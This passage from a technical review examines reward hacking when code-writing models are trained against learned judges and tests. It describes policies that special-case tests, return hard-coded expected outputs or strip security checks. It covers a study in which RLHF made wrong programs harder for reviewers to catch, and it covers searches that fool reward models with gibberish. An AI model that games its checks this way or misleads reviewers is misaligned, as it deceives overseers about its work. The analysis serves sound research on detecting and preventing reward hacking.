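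AceCodeRM caused no collapse, but the policy's performance fell steadily. The reported average was 32.4%, still well above the 25.0% before training, so the decline must have followed an early gain. Over-optimisation can produce this pattern, but Zhu and colleagues do not say whether AceCodeRM's score rose during the decline, so a noisy signal could explain it equally well. With CodeScaler, the policy reached 39.6% on the same enlarged set, one point more than without the extra problems.

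Shum and colleagues attribute judge B's failure to an unreliable signal, which would make it a case of noise. But the policy could also have exploited the high scores that the judge gave to failed attempts. The collapse in the success rate is consistent with both explanations.

The pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers planted systematic errors in a checker for a simple non-coding task. Some patterns only delayed learning, others made it level off early, and others made it collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's J (the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts) predicted the outcome well. Training can also stall when the judge makes no errors. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which a perfectly accurate verifier left the policy with almost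 nothing to learn from.

A collapse can be reward hacking if the failing output earns reward elsewhere. *$V_1$* (2026) describes such a case in a system that trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, with separate rewards for correct programs and correct verdicts. If the model practises judging on pairs in which both programs are wrong, it can raise its reward for judging by writing empty programs, which are useless but easy to recognise as wrong. It can also hedge as a judge by giving every program a score of 0.5, so the system rewards only scores close to 0 or 1.

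For CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues extended one run from 250 to 650 steps and plotted the judge's score and the share of correct programs, which rose together throughout. They take this as confirmation that no reward hacking occurred. It is good evidence that over-optimisation had not set in by step 650 in this run, which used a KL penalty. They found that the penalty helped to keep training with judges stable.

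It doesn't rule out smaller-scale hacking. In the three-group example, blind-spot programs were already spreading while correctness was still rising, and neither curve would have shown a problem. To detect this, a developer has to track how many of the wrong programs the judge accepts, as Wang did for mathematics. Because CodeScaler is known to prefer long programs, a developer could also check whether a policy trained on its score writes longer code than one trained on tests.

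### Adding the judge's score to the test result

Shum and colleagues got their best results by using tests and the judge together. With s as the judge's score, between 0 and 1, an attempt receives

- 1 + s if it passes the tests
- s if it finishes but fails them
- −0.5 + s if it does not finish

An attempt that passes the tests therefore always gets at least as much reward as one that fails, however highly the judge scores the failing attempt. The judge mainly ranks attempts that have the same test result.

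Shum and colleagues trained an agent with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, on this combined reward. It solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone. An agent trained on the judge alone improved faster at first but did less well later, which they attribute to errors in the judge's scores. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks. The last row shows results with a judge that was trained on only 5,000 examples and had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

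| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poor judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward's 3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 of 500 tasks, a small margin for one comparison, but it also came first on all four other benchmarks, so the advantage is probably real. The good judge alone did about as well as tests alone. The choice of judge affected performance far more than the choice between the good judge and tests.

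Even with the combined reward, the judge can still train the policy towards code that fails the tests. Suppose a group contains four median functions, and the tests include a list of even length, so only the correct function passes.

| Program | Judge's score | Combined reward | Push from tests alone | Push from combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct median | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.73 | +1.54 |
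| Middle element | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.58 | +0.22 |
| Unsorted | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.81 |
| Unsorted | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

The middle-element function fails the tests, but the judge's high score raises it above the group's average, so the update makes the model slightly more likely to write it. If the tests had covered only odd-length lists, both of the top functions would have passed, and the wrong one would have been reinforced more, at +1.06 compared with +0.94.

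The judge has most influence when every attempt in a group fails, because the tests then affect the combined reward only through whether an attempt finished. If the four scores are 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives the top failure an advantage of +1.41, almost as large as that of the correct median above. A difference of 0.02 in the judge's scores can therefore affect what the policy learns on the hardest problems, where the judge is also most likely to be wrong. An all-fail group can still be useful if the judge gives the highest score to the attempt that came closest.

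Masud and colleagues' survey recommends the stricter approach of using tests as a gate, and warns against weighted sums in which a learned score can make up for failed tests. Posterior-GRPO, one of the methods it covers, adds a learned reward for good reasoning only if the program has passed the tests. With this gate, the middle-element function in the table would keep its push of −0.58. However, the policy would again learn nothing from groups in which every program fails.

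They also ask developers to report how closely the judge's scores agree with the tests, and to watch for the point in training where reward and accuracy diverge. The judge can also keep learning from test results during training. *ExecuCritic* (2026) updates its judge on the same programs as the policy and uses the judge's score as a bonus on top of the tests. The paper reports that tying the judge to execution helped prevent reward hacking in its experiments.

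### How many wrong programs the tests accept

CodeScaler, AceCodeRM and the judges of Shum and colleagues all learned from test results, and the benchmarks that rank the policies trained with them also use tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how easily code can pass such tests without a proper fix. The audit first appeared in June 2026, and later revisions corrected its main figure.

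Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and told it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Another model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on each passing patch and on the reference fix. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input.

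With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. This figure was corrected from 28.6% because the supposed attacks on three tasks were the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch switched off the repair only when particular test functions called the code. Another returned the exact text that the test expected.

These rates overstate how many patches are wrong, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also saw an excerpt from the reference fix, which a policy in training does not. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. How easy the same tests appear to exploit thus depends heavily on the attacker, and a stronger policy may find gaps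 that a weaker one missed.

The audit also examined patches not written as attacks. SWE-smith, one of the collections Shum and colleagues took training tasks from, includes successful attempts that its makers used to train an agent. Rajan ran 873 of these alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently on an input from the bug report. After a model reviewed these cases, 6.9% of the 873 counted as wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. Other model reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%. The same process gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another of the collections. One accepted patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table, and another removed a security check from a login service.

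A judge trained on such attempts would learn to treat these patches as successes. A label error of 5% to 10% may do little harm if the errors are scattered, but special-casing a test is a recognisable style of programming that a judge could learn to reward. Nobody has shown that this happened to Shum and colleagues' judge, and Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training. A preregistered experiment cited in the audit found that leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out MBPP tasks.

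Models also exploit the gaps much less often when they aren't asked to. On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark, an attacker found wrong patches that passed for 8.0% of the tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed that 0.9% were wrong. Both figures are lower bounds, and both rely on models to identify the wrong patches, with no human check.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. A judge trained on such verdicts would learn to mark down correct fixes. The SWE-bench Verified success rates that Shum and colleagues report include both incorrect solutions that passed and correct ones that failed.

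Repairing the tests is harder than finding the gaps in them. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, and 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. An LLM judge then decided which new tests worked, but 30 of its 61 approvals that could be checked by running the code were wrong. Human effort helps but leaves gaps. Repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2 took 404 hours, and Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

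A formal verifier avoids the problem of untested inputs because it proves that a program meets a written specification on every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses one as the reward. The policy earns partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds, which avoids the sparse signal of a pass-or-fail reward. The share of held-out tasks with verified programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another.

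However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not capture what the user wants. One common definition of a median is a value such that at least half of the list is no larger than it and at least half is no smaller. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the value 3 meets both conditions. The middle-element program returns a value that meets them for every non-empty list, so a verifier with this specification would correctly prove that the program satisfies it, and the policy would earn full reward for a program that its user considers wrong.

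## When the human reviewers are the weak point

A judge trained on human verdicts learns any mistakes the reviewers share. Many of the failures described so far arose because a judge's verdicts differed from those of the people or tests it learned from. But even a judge that reproduced the reviewers' verdicts perfectly would reward the incorrect programs they accept, and a policy could learn to write more of them.

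### Judge error and reviewer error

Let j(x) be the judge's score for a program x, h(x) the share of reviewers who would accept it, and c(x) its true correctness, which is 1 or 0. The difference between score and truth then splits into two parts:

j(x) − c(x) = [j(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − c(x)]

The first bracket is judge error and the second is reviewer error. More verdicts from the same reviewers reduce judge error, as long as they cover the kinds of program the policy writes. They leave reviewer error unchanged, because h(x) doesn't depend on how many verdicts the developers collect.

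Suppose reviewers test median functions only on lists of odd length. They all accept the middle-element version, and one in ten rejects a fully correct function after misreading its extra branch for even lengths. A perfect copy of these reviewers scores the wrong program 1.0 and the correct one 0.9. In the three-group example, which had the same scores, strong optimisation replaced nearly all the correct programs with wrong ones. Raising the number of verdicts on the correct function from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of its estimated score from 0.03 to 0.003, but the estimate still converges to 0.9. A majority vote of five reviewers would accept the correct function 99.1% of the time, since their misreadings are independent, but it would also accept the middle-element version every time. The developers need a different kind of label, such as one from a reviewer who has to test a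 list of even length.

### A reward that imitates hurried reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a policy's programs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The programming half of the study used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. The policy, a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate reference solutions and then trained with PPO on about 2,200 problems.

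Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a judge, so they wrote a rule to imitate the reviewers. In a pilot study, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs by the starting policy passed. The rule's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.59, nearly as well as human reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Passing every test correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

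The reviewers were ten university students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. Each had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run test cases. They earned $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. They judged programs that the starting policy and the trained policy had written for 250 problems, without knowing which policy had written which program. No reviewer saw the same problem twice.

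Reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the policy was trained, but the share of correct programs hardly changed. The reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false-positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't depend on which problems each version could solve. Reviewers put slightly more effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests, with more variety. When they accepted a wrong program, they were usually 75% confident, not 100%.

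### How the programs became harder to check

The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, even though those tests had played no part in training. In one problem, the program had to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve a queue of people paying with notes of 25, 50 and 100 rubles. The starting policy's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and the reviewer spotted this quickly. The trained policy's program had no such obvious mistake. It was wrong, but it passed all five of the reviewer's tests, and the reviewer accepted it.

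The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so reviewers relied more on tests and less on reading. For one problem, the starting policy's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained policy's only 32.6%. The better program was clearly structured, and the reviewer saw that it missed a condition. The reviewer couldn't follow the worse program, wrote three tests for it and accepted it when all three passed. The reward used in training took no account of readability, but a reward could favour programs that are easy to check.

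To test whether the incomplete reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained another policy that was rewarded only for programs that passed every APPS test. Reviewers judged its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved, and approval and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. The reviewers' confidence also became a better predictor of whether they were right. Most of the rise in false positives therefore came from rewarding programs for passing the sort of tests a hurried reviewer writes, rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

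Reading the policy's activations did not expose the problem. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a simple classifier on its activations detected that code with an AUC of 99.3%. In this study, a similar classifier did little better than chance on the incorrect programs.

### Objections and a partial replication

The study was small. Wen and colleagues trained one fairly weak model on one set of contest problems, and the ten reviewers were students. Error rates rose for nine of the ten, but the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). The main result also follows partly from the study's design. The reward was designed to resemble the reviewers' tests, so it is not very surprising that the trained model's programs passed those tests more often. The change in style is harder to predict from the reward, since two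 simple tests do not directly favour tangled code.

The training set-up might explain the style. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the published code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, so the policy could not read them in full. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in the original forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. If the run with the full set of tests used the same limits, the limits alone cannot explain the difference in false positives between the two runs.

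The objections are more serious for the other half of the study, in which a policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to settle the answer. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. When they gave both models the full story, used a newer policy and asked it to reason before answering, the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. When they again removed most of the story, accuracy fell to near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the original result may depend on the older model or the original prompts.

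Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but object that the experiment shows little about how strong this effect is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues replied in the forum post that popular training software often truncates text, that real reviewers don't have time to read long documents, and that they had deliberately chosen flawed rewards but had not rewarded deception. This reply defends the study as a demonstration of what a flawed reward can do, but it weakens the original claim that standard practice produces the effect. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming policy or repeat any of the human reviews, so their work neither confirms nor overturns the programming result.

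Ten minutes is also a short time to review a difficult program. More time might help, but reviewers would still miss some bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience, drawn from the people OpenAI paid to rate ChatGPT's answers. The reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they still missed many bugs that other reviewers had inserted, partly because they lacked knowledge of particular libraries. These bugs were deliberately subtle, so the result does not show how often such reviewers miss ordinary ones.

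### Giving reviewers a model's critique

McAleese and colleagues tried to reduce reviewer error by giving reviewers help. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and an answer containing code, quote suspicious passages and explain what might be wrong with them. The training worked like this:

1. A reviewer edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug and writes down what it is.
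2. Models write several critiques of the altered answer.
3. The same reviewer ranks the critiques, knowing which bug they should mention.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and PPO trains the critic on its score.

Reviewers can check each critique against the inserted bug, which is a known fault. Without one, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse. But the critic still learns from a learned judge, so it could in principle find critiques that score well without being right. A further search step adds to this risk by generating 28 critiques and picking the one with the best combination of predicted rating and number of passages quoted.

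In one published example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, which would also let through files in `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness, which ordinary tests would probably have missed, but it also exaggerated the seriousness of other features of the code.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into answers than human reviewers did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier reviewer had noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, raters preferred the results to unaided reviewers' critiques in 60% of cases. These human-AI teams covered more of the serious problems than people working alone. They also reported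 fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but did not cover more problems than it did.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024) announced plans to use model critics in the company's labelling work, but it found that invented bugs were more common in the model's critiques than in human ones. The rate was lower than ChatGPT's but "still quite high" in absolute terms. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and nobody knew which balance would produce the best training labels. The paper acknowledges that reviewers sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

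McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison suggests that critics can find errors that people overlook, but it overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

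McAleese and colleagues found that critiques did not significantly help reviewers tell correct solutions to hard contest problems from incorrect ones. They sampled many solutions until they had pairs in which one passed the tests and the other failed, then gave reviewers 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution without the search step, so a stronger one might have done better. Still, this is the least encouraging result and the most relevant to a policy under optimisation. The wrong programs came from extensive search, as a policy's most successful errors do, and far less computation went into looking for the flaw.

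The researchers also did not train a policy on labels from assisted reviewers. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better policy, and warned that critics might introduce "new consistent biases" into the labels. If a critic's comments never cover lists of even length, reviewers who rely on them may agree with each other more often and still accept the same wrong median function. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting reviewers has not tested its methods on misleading errors like this.

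### From labelling aid to automatic reviewer

OpenAI's later work moved from short answers to whole software projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent, that can search a repository and run code. Both abilities helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. They designed it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

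P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real finding saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. An automated reviewer should then comment if it is at least 21% likely to be right. Developers tend to stop using a tool they find too noisy, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their tool would miss some bugs. But they recommend that a training reward catch as many errors as possible, even if it sometimes penalises good code. They also warn against using one model for both purposes, because a policy that learns to score well on the reward may pick up habits that make its code harder to review.

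The reviewer commented on 36% of the proposed changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's code, though they admit they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. In a separate test, cutting the reviewer's computation reduced the share of bugs it found more sharply on Codex's code than on human code. This test contained only bugs that people had already identified, so it cannot reveal the errors that matter most here, which both the people and the reviewer miss.

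Other recent work gives mixed evidence that these reviews help people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but no more serious ones. The reviews changed what the developers paid attention to but did not save them time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models both reject correct programs and accept wrong ones, sometimes with persuasive explanations that do not support the verdict. More elaborate prompts could make this worse. A fluent critique may therefore lead a human reviewer who sees only the explanation to make more mistakes.

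*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether, but concedes that a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make when writing code. It recommends specialised models for security checks. But the mathematics experiments showed that judges from different model families can accept many of the same wrong answers. Running the code on inputs that neither the policy nor the reviewer chose would provide more independent evidence.

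## Adversarial examples in image classifiers and how far the comparison holds

The errors of code judges resemble an older problem in image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "truck" to pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that they could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. More generally, an adversarial input is one found by search or optimisation that makes a model err, whether or not anyone intended the error.

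### Small changes that a search can find

Szegedy and colleagues took a picture x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier assign that label to x + r. They could not solve this exactly, so they used a standard optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the pixels. It succeeded on every picture they tried, with every network they studied. In one demonstration, they picked pictures at random and altered them so that the network AlexNet labelled them as ostriches.

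Random changes cause far fewer errors than optimised ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until the digits were hardly readable, and about half of them still got the right label. The optimiser's changes were about 6% as large, but the networks they targeted got every digit wrong.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the large number of pixels. If a classifier's score for a label is a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker who moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

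A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker moves each value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the label is right, those odds rise more than 30,000-fold. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

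Modern networks aren't linear, but their designers make them behave almost linearly over small distances because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore compute a damaging change in one step:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a network with parameters θ on a picture x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the direction. In the best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007 to each pixel value, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. On MNIST, a larger change that still left the digits readable made one network misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

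Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. When they moved an image of a digit steadily further in the direction of the gradient, the network kept mislabeling it over a wide range. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare points scattered close to every ordinary picture. Broad regions are easier to find than isolated points, which matters for a policy that can only find a judge's errors by writing programs.

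### Predictive features that people do not notice

A network may also rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines such patterns for a task in which each picture x has a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A feature that is useful but not robust helps classify ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make it indicate the wrong label.

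They tested whether these features exist on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They gave each training picture a new target label.
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label.
3. They trained a new network on the altered pictures with the new labels, so that a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

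The new network got 63.3% right when the target labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after ordinary training. In a second version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in the training set pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't rely on such information, so this explains only part of the problem.

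A code judge can learn a similar shortcut, as did the one that treated sorting as a sign of a correct median function. The shortcut may help the judge on ordinary programs, but a policy can exploit it to score higher without making fewer mistakes in its code.

### Errors that different models share

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Image changes designed to fool a network trained on one half raised the error rate of networks trained on the other half from about 2% to between 5% and 8%. Enlarging the changes by roughly two thirds raised the error rate to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size left it below 3%.

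Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this transfer to networks learning similar weights from similar data. When a complex network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues similarly suggest that transfer happens because different networks learn the same fragile features. They trained five network designs on the pictures that looked mislabelled. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

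Combining models gives little protection when they share errors. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks and altered digits to fool only one of them, but the combined classifier still misclassified 87.9% of the altered digits. Zhou similarly found that a panel of language-model judges from three model families passed more than half of the wrong answers.

### Training against the worst case

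The usual defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the classifier's loss. The inner part finds the change δ that raises the loss most on each picture. The outer part finds the parameters θ that minimize the average of these highest losses. If the loss were small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed.

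Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking several gradient steps and pulling the picture back within the allowed limit after each one. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The trained network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. Without adversarial training, the same design classified 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly. Networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to resist those but had no resistance to attacks with several steps.

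Progress since then has been slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with a standard set of strong attacks and records each network's robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still classifies correctly. The table shows three of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, under the same limit of 8 levels.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
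| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked defence | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The highest-ranked defence, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It still fails on about a quarter of the test images, although the task has only ten classes and the changes are small. On RobustBench's version with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. On ImageNet, which has larger images, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies between 26% and 64%, even though the attacker may change each value by only 4 levels.

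All of these figures are upper limits, because a better attack may find more failures. One defence on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers added attacks they had made for a related network. Making a network robust can also lower its accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than ordinary networks of the same design.

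Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason for the slow progress. They studied all the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like noise to people. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network accepted as cats, for example, varied in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. The accepted images therefore fill so much of the space that almost any image is close to one of them.

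Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images varied in fewer directions tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust ones accepted far more images than people would. The comparison with people may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because people also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and other images that a set of photographs leaves out. The correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust.

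### Gibberish and Go

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found a similar weakness in reward models that score chat answers, which suggests that the problem is not specific to images and is relevant to judges of code. They trained a language model with GRPO to raise a reward model's score, and scrambled its output before passing it to the reward model. One method replaced every token, the unit of text a model writes, with another according to a fixed random table. The language model could therefore write ordinary sentences while the reward model received nonsense.

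The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that had ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models. The table shows its scores for answers to 100 test prompts not used in the training. An attack succeeded if its answer scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Answer | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
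| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's answer repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The reward model gave low scores to most nonsense, as the results for random tokens show, and the high scores appeared only after a search. A developer who tested it on random text would therefore have found nothing wrong. A second Skywork model, built on a Qwen model, was also vulnerable, with success rates of 93% and 98% for two ways of scrambling.

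An ordinary policy is unlikely to write such text. Zhang and colleagues used the scrambling to push the search into nonsense, and they used no KL penalty. A normal language model would also give the nonsense an extremely low probability. That fits the search by Kwa and colleagues, which found no token sequence that a policy could exploit while staying close to its starting point. For code, *CodeScaler*'s syntax check would reject plain nonsense but not nonsense inside a comment. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such a comment would raise a code judge's score.

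The board game Go provides an example with no text or pictures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy was to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones, rather than to play Go well. KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save it. Other strong Go programs lost to the same strategy, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo had become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, but those games had evidently not prepared it for this kind of position.

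The effect therefore also occurs outside images. In all three cases, a model performed very well on ordinary inputs but failed on inputs that an optimiser had found.

### What carries over to judges of code

A judge's accuracy on ordinary programs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the programs that training will find. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the leaderboard table has an accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The figures differ because accuracy is an average over typical pictures, while robust accuracy is measured under the worst change to each picture. Optimisation against a judge falls somewhere between these two cases, because training shifts the policy towards high-scoring programs without finding the very highest-scoring ones.

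The search also requires no intent to deceive. The gradient formula of Goodfellow and colleagues only calculates which way to move each pixel. Similarly, GRPO makes a program more likely if it scored above its group's average, whatever the reason for the score. Fluent wrong answers became common in this way when researchers trained policies on school mathematics, although nobody had instructed them to mislead the judge. A developer therefore can't prevent the problem just by making sure the policy has no hostile goals.

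### Differences that make gaming easier or harder

The image attackers described above have to stay close to a picture whose label they know, but a policy can write any program. This makes gaming easier by giving the policy many more places to find an error in the judge. It also makes defence harder. A slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so adversarial training can reuse the original label. But a small change to a program can change whether it is correct, as when one added line that handles lists of even length fixes the middle-element median. The developer therefore has to check every new program. A KL penalty restricts the policy somewhat by limiting how improbable a program may be, but it does not limit how far the program's behaviour may stray from that of a correct one.

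A policy can raise its score by writing correct programs, as happened in the long *CodeScaler* run, whereas an image attacker gains only when the classifier errs, because the correct label never changes. Gaming is therefore less likely while the policy can still improve. On tasks it cannot solve, exploiting an error in the judge may be the only way left to raise its score.

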